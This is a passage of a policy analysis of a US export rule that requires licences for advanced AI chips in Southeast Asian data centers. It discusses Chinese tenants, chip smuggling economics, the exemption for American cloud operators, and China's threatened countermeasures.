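Fu also describes the drawbacks. Buyers worry about where their data goes, more countries are requiring companies to keep data at home, and buying tokens doesn't train local engineers. Runjian says it is still developing encryption that would let it process questions without being able to read them. Serving foreign customers also uses up Chinese computing capacity. Signed agreements and one site in Nanning are weak evidence that token factories can replace a regional industry.

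The low threshold for rented compute has a weakness. A Chinese company might want to rent 1,000 H100s in Jakarta to answer Indonesian shoppers' questions. If BIS refuses the licence, the company can serve those shoppers from Nanning with chips it already has. The US would then lose a sale of American chips and its ability to monitor the customer, and would hardly slow Chinese AI development. The case for refusal is much stronger when a lab wants the chips for training.

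American restrictions are also blamed for problems they only partly cause. Fu cites a report that the restrictions lengthened waits for advanced AI chips in Vietnam from 8 weeks to 26. But by November, supply chain shortages had buyers waiting at least 26 weeks for new B300s, so Vietnamese companies might not get them much sooner even without a licence requirement.

### Where the tenants could go

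A large Chinese tenant gains little by moving from Malaysia to Japan or Finland, because the control on rented compute also applies there. Deals in Japan are already under review, according to Garcia Herrero, and the control may cover ByteDance's data centers in Finland. The tenant's remaining options are data centers in the United States and small, separate rentals.

Local and Western customers can move more easily. A Singaporean company without Chinese tenants may build in Manila or Osaka instead of Johor, because it needs a licence to put chips in Johor but not in the other two. Investors were already asking about Thailand in July because Malaysia had become stricter on water and power. The November rule removed most of Thailand's advantage by listing both countries.

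In September, before the rule, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) forecast that the data center capacity Chinese internet giants lease overseas would double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. That figure excludes the hundreds of thousands of GPUs they rent from Western clouds. The paper also counts over 24 gigawatts in China itself, more than in the rest of Asia-Pacific combined, and says builders there routinely finish a 100-megawatt site in under a year.

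Chinese companies that lose access to Johor therefore have plenty of buildings at home, but they lack advanced chips to put in them, which could make smuggling more attractive. Stan reports that a B300 server costs up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen. Renting its eight chips at $7.19 per chip per hour costs about $504,000 a year, so a smuggled server at the top price costs as much as renting for almost seven years. While renting was easy, few companies had a good reason to pay that much. Now more of them may have one, and smugglers will earn more from each server. The new licence requirement for the five countries should make smuggling harder there, but it leaves routes through other countries open.

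### American operators: security or favour?

American cloud companies are exempt from licensing, so they stand to gain customers, and perhaps data centres, from local rivals that have to wait for licences. The exemption has a security rationale, and it does not cover large rentals of computing power to Chinese customers, although including those would have benefited the companies most.

Some of the gain is harder to justify on security grounds. The exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on how well it checks its customers or guards its chips. A Singaporean operator needs a licence even if it is far more careful than an American one, which needs only a supplier that files reports. If BIS cared only about diversion, it could give the same exemption to any operator that accepted inspections and disclosed its large tenants.

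The exemption probably reduces smuggling and also gives American companies a commercial advantage. Licence decisions will show how much BIS cares about each. If it quickly approves local operators with good records, they will lose little. If approvals take months while American companies take their customers, Southeast Asian governments will have good reason to see the rule as industrial policy. They may also worry about dependence, since Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

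### The case for spreading American chips

Critics of tight controls think the United States is safer if the rest of the world builds its AI on American technology. Jensen Huang opposed limits on AI chip exports while he ran Nvidia, and David Sacks and ITIF have made similar arguments. Fedasiuk agrees, except about sales to China itself.

They argue that engineers who learn to write software for Nvidia's chips are reluctant to switch, so a country that builds on those chips today will probably buy them again. The revenue pays for research that keeps American chips ahead. The buyers also remain under US export jurisdiction, and Washington can threaten to withhold the next generation if they misbehave. On this view, if Washington turns those buyers away, Huawei gets their money, their feedback and eventually their loyalty. In ten years, a second set of chips, software and models might be in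 wide use, outside US control.

The Trump administration adopted much of this view in July 2025, when it set up the American AI Exports Program by executive order. Under the programme, the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign markets. The government can support the packages it selects with federal loans, guarantees and diplomacy, but they must still comply with export controls.

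Phillips-Robins and colleagues also want the United States to build AI infrastructure with partners abroad, but for a different reason. They argue that no democracy can build enough alone and propose a coalition that shares electric power, capital and supply chains. Because they aim to keep most AI computing in democracies, their argument supports choosing partners carefully rather than selling to everyone.

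The argument for spreading chips is strong for customers like a Malaysian bank but much weaker for ByteDance. A bank that buys Nvidia chips may become a loyal customer, whereas a Chinese lab that trains on them in Johor can release a model that competes with American ones and runs on any chip. The Chinese government will push that lab towards Huawei as soon as Huawei can supply it, whatever the US allows in the meantime. Supporters who want to keep the lab as a customer therefore have to assume that its habit of using Nvidia's software will outweigh that pressure.

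Chinese chipmakers are also currently short of production capacity rather than buyers, so turning away Malaysia would do little to speed them up. This would change if SMIC expanded as quickly as SemiAnalysis expects and Chinese memory improved. The warning about Huawei is therefore a better reason to review the restrictions regularly than to drop them now.

The November rule favours one version of the export programme, in which American companies own and run the data centers abroad. Host governments that want American chips under local ownership are getting less than the slogan of an exported American "stack" suggests.

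### China's response and the trade truce

On 17 November, a day after BIS published the rule, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Ministry did not specify the countermeasures.

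China's best-known option is to restrict exports of critical minerals, especially rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and many electronic parts. Garcia Herrero considers this a source of huge leverage. The rule would then also hurt American carmakers and arms manufacturers that have nothing to do with Johor. But export restrictions could also end the trade truce, which benefits China too, so threatening them may serve Beijing better than imposing them.

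The truce ends on 10 January 2027, nine days before the comment period on the rule closes and five weeks before existing data centers need their licences. This timing gives both governments a reason to bargain over the rule before operators know how strictly BIS will apply it. BIS set a precedent when it suspended its rule on companies owned by listed firms after the truce in 2025.

Dropping the rule in a deal with China might be worthwhile if China offered enough in return, but it would disadvantage the companies that had complied. Operators that had already dropped their Chinese tenants would have needlessly lost income that those that waited had kept. More companies would then wait before complying with the next restriction. Congress could limit this risk by writing controls into law, and Wen reports that lawmakers are trying to add several export control measures to the annual defence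 bill.
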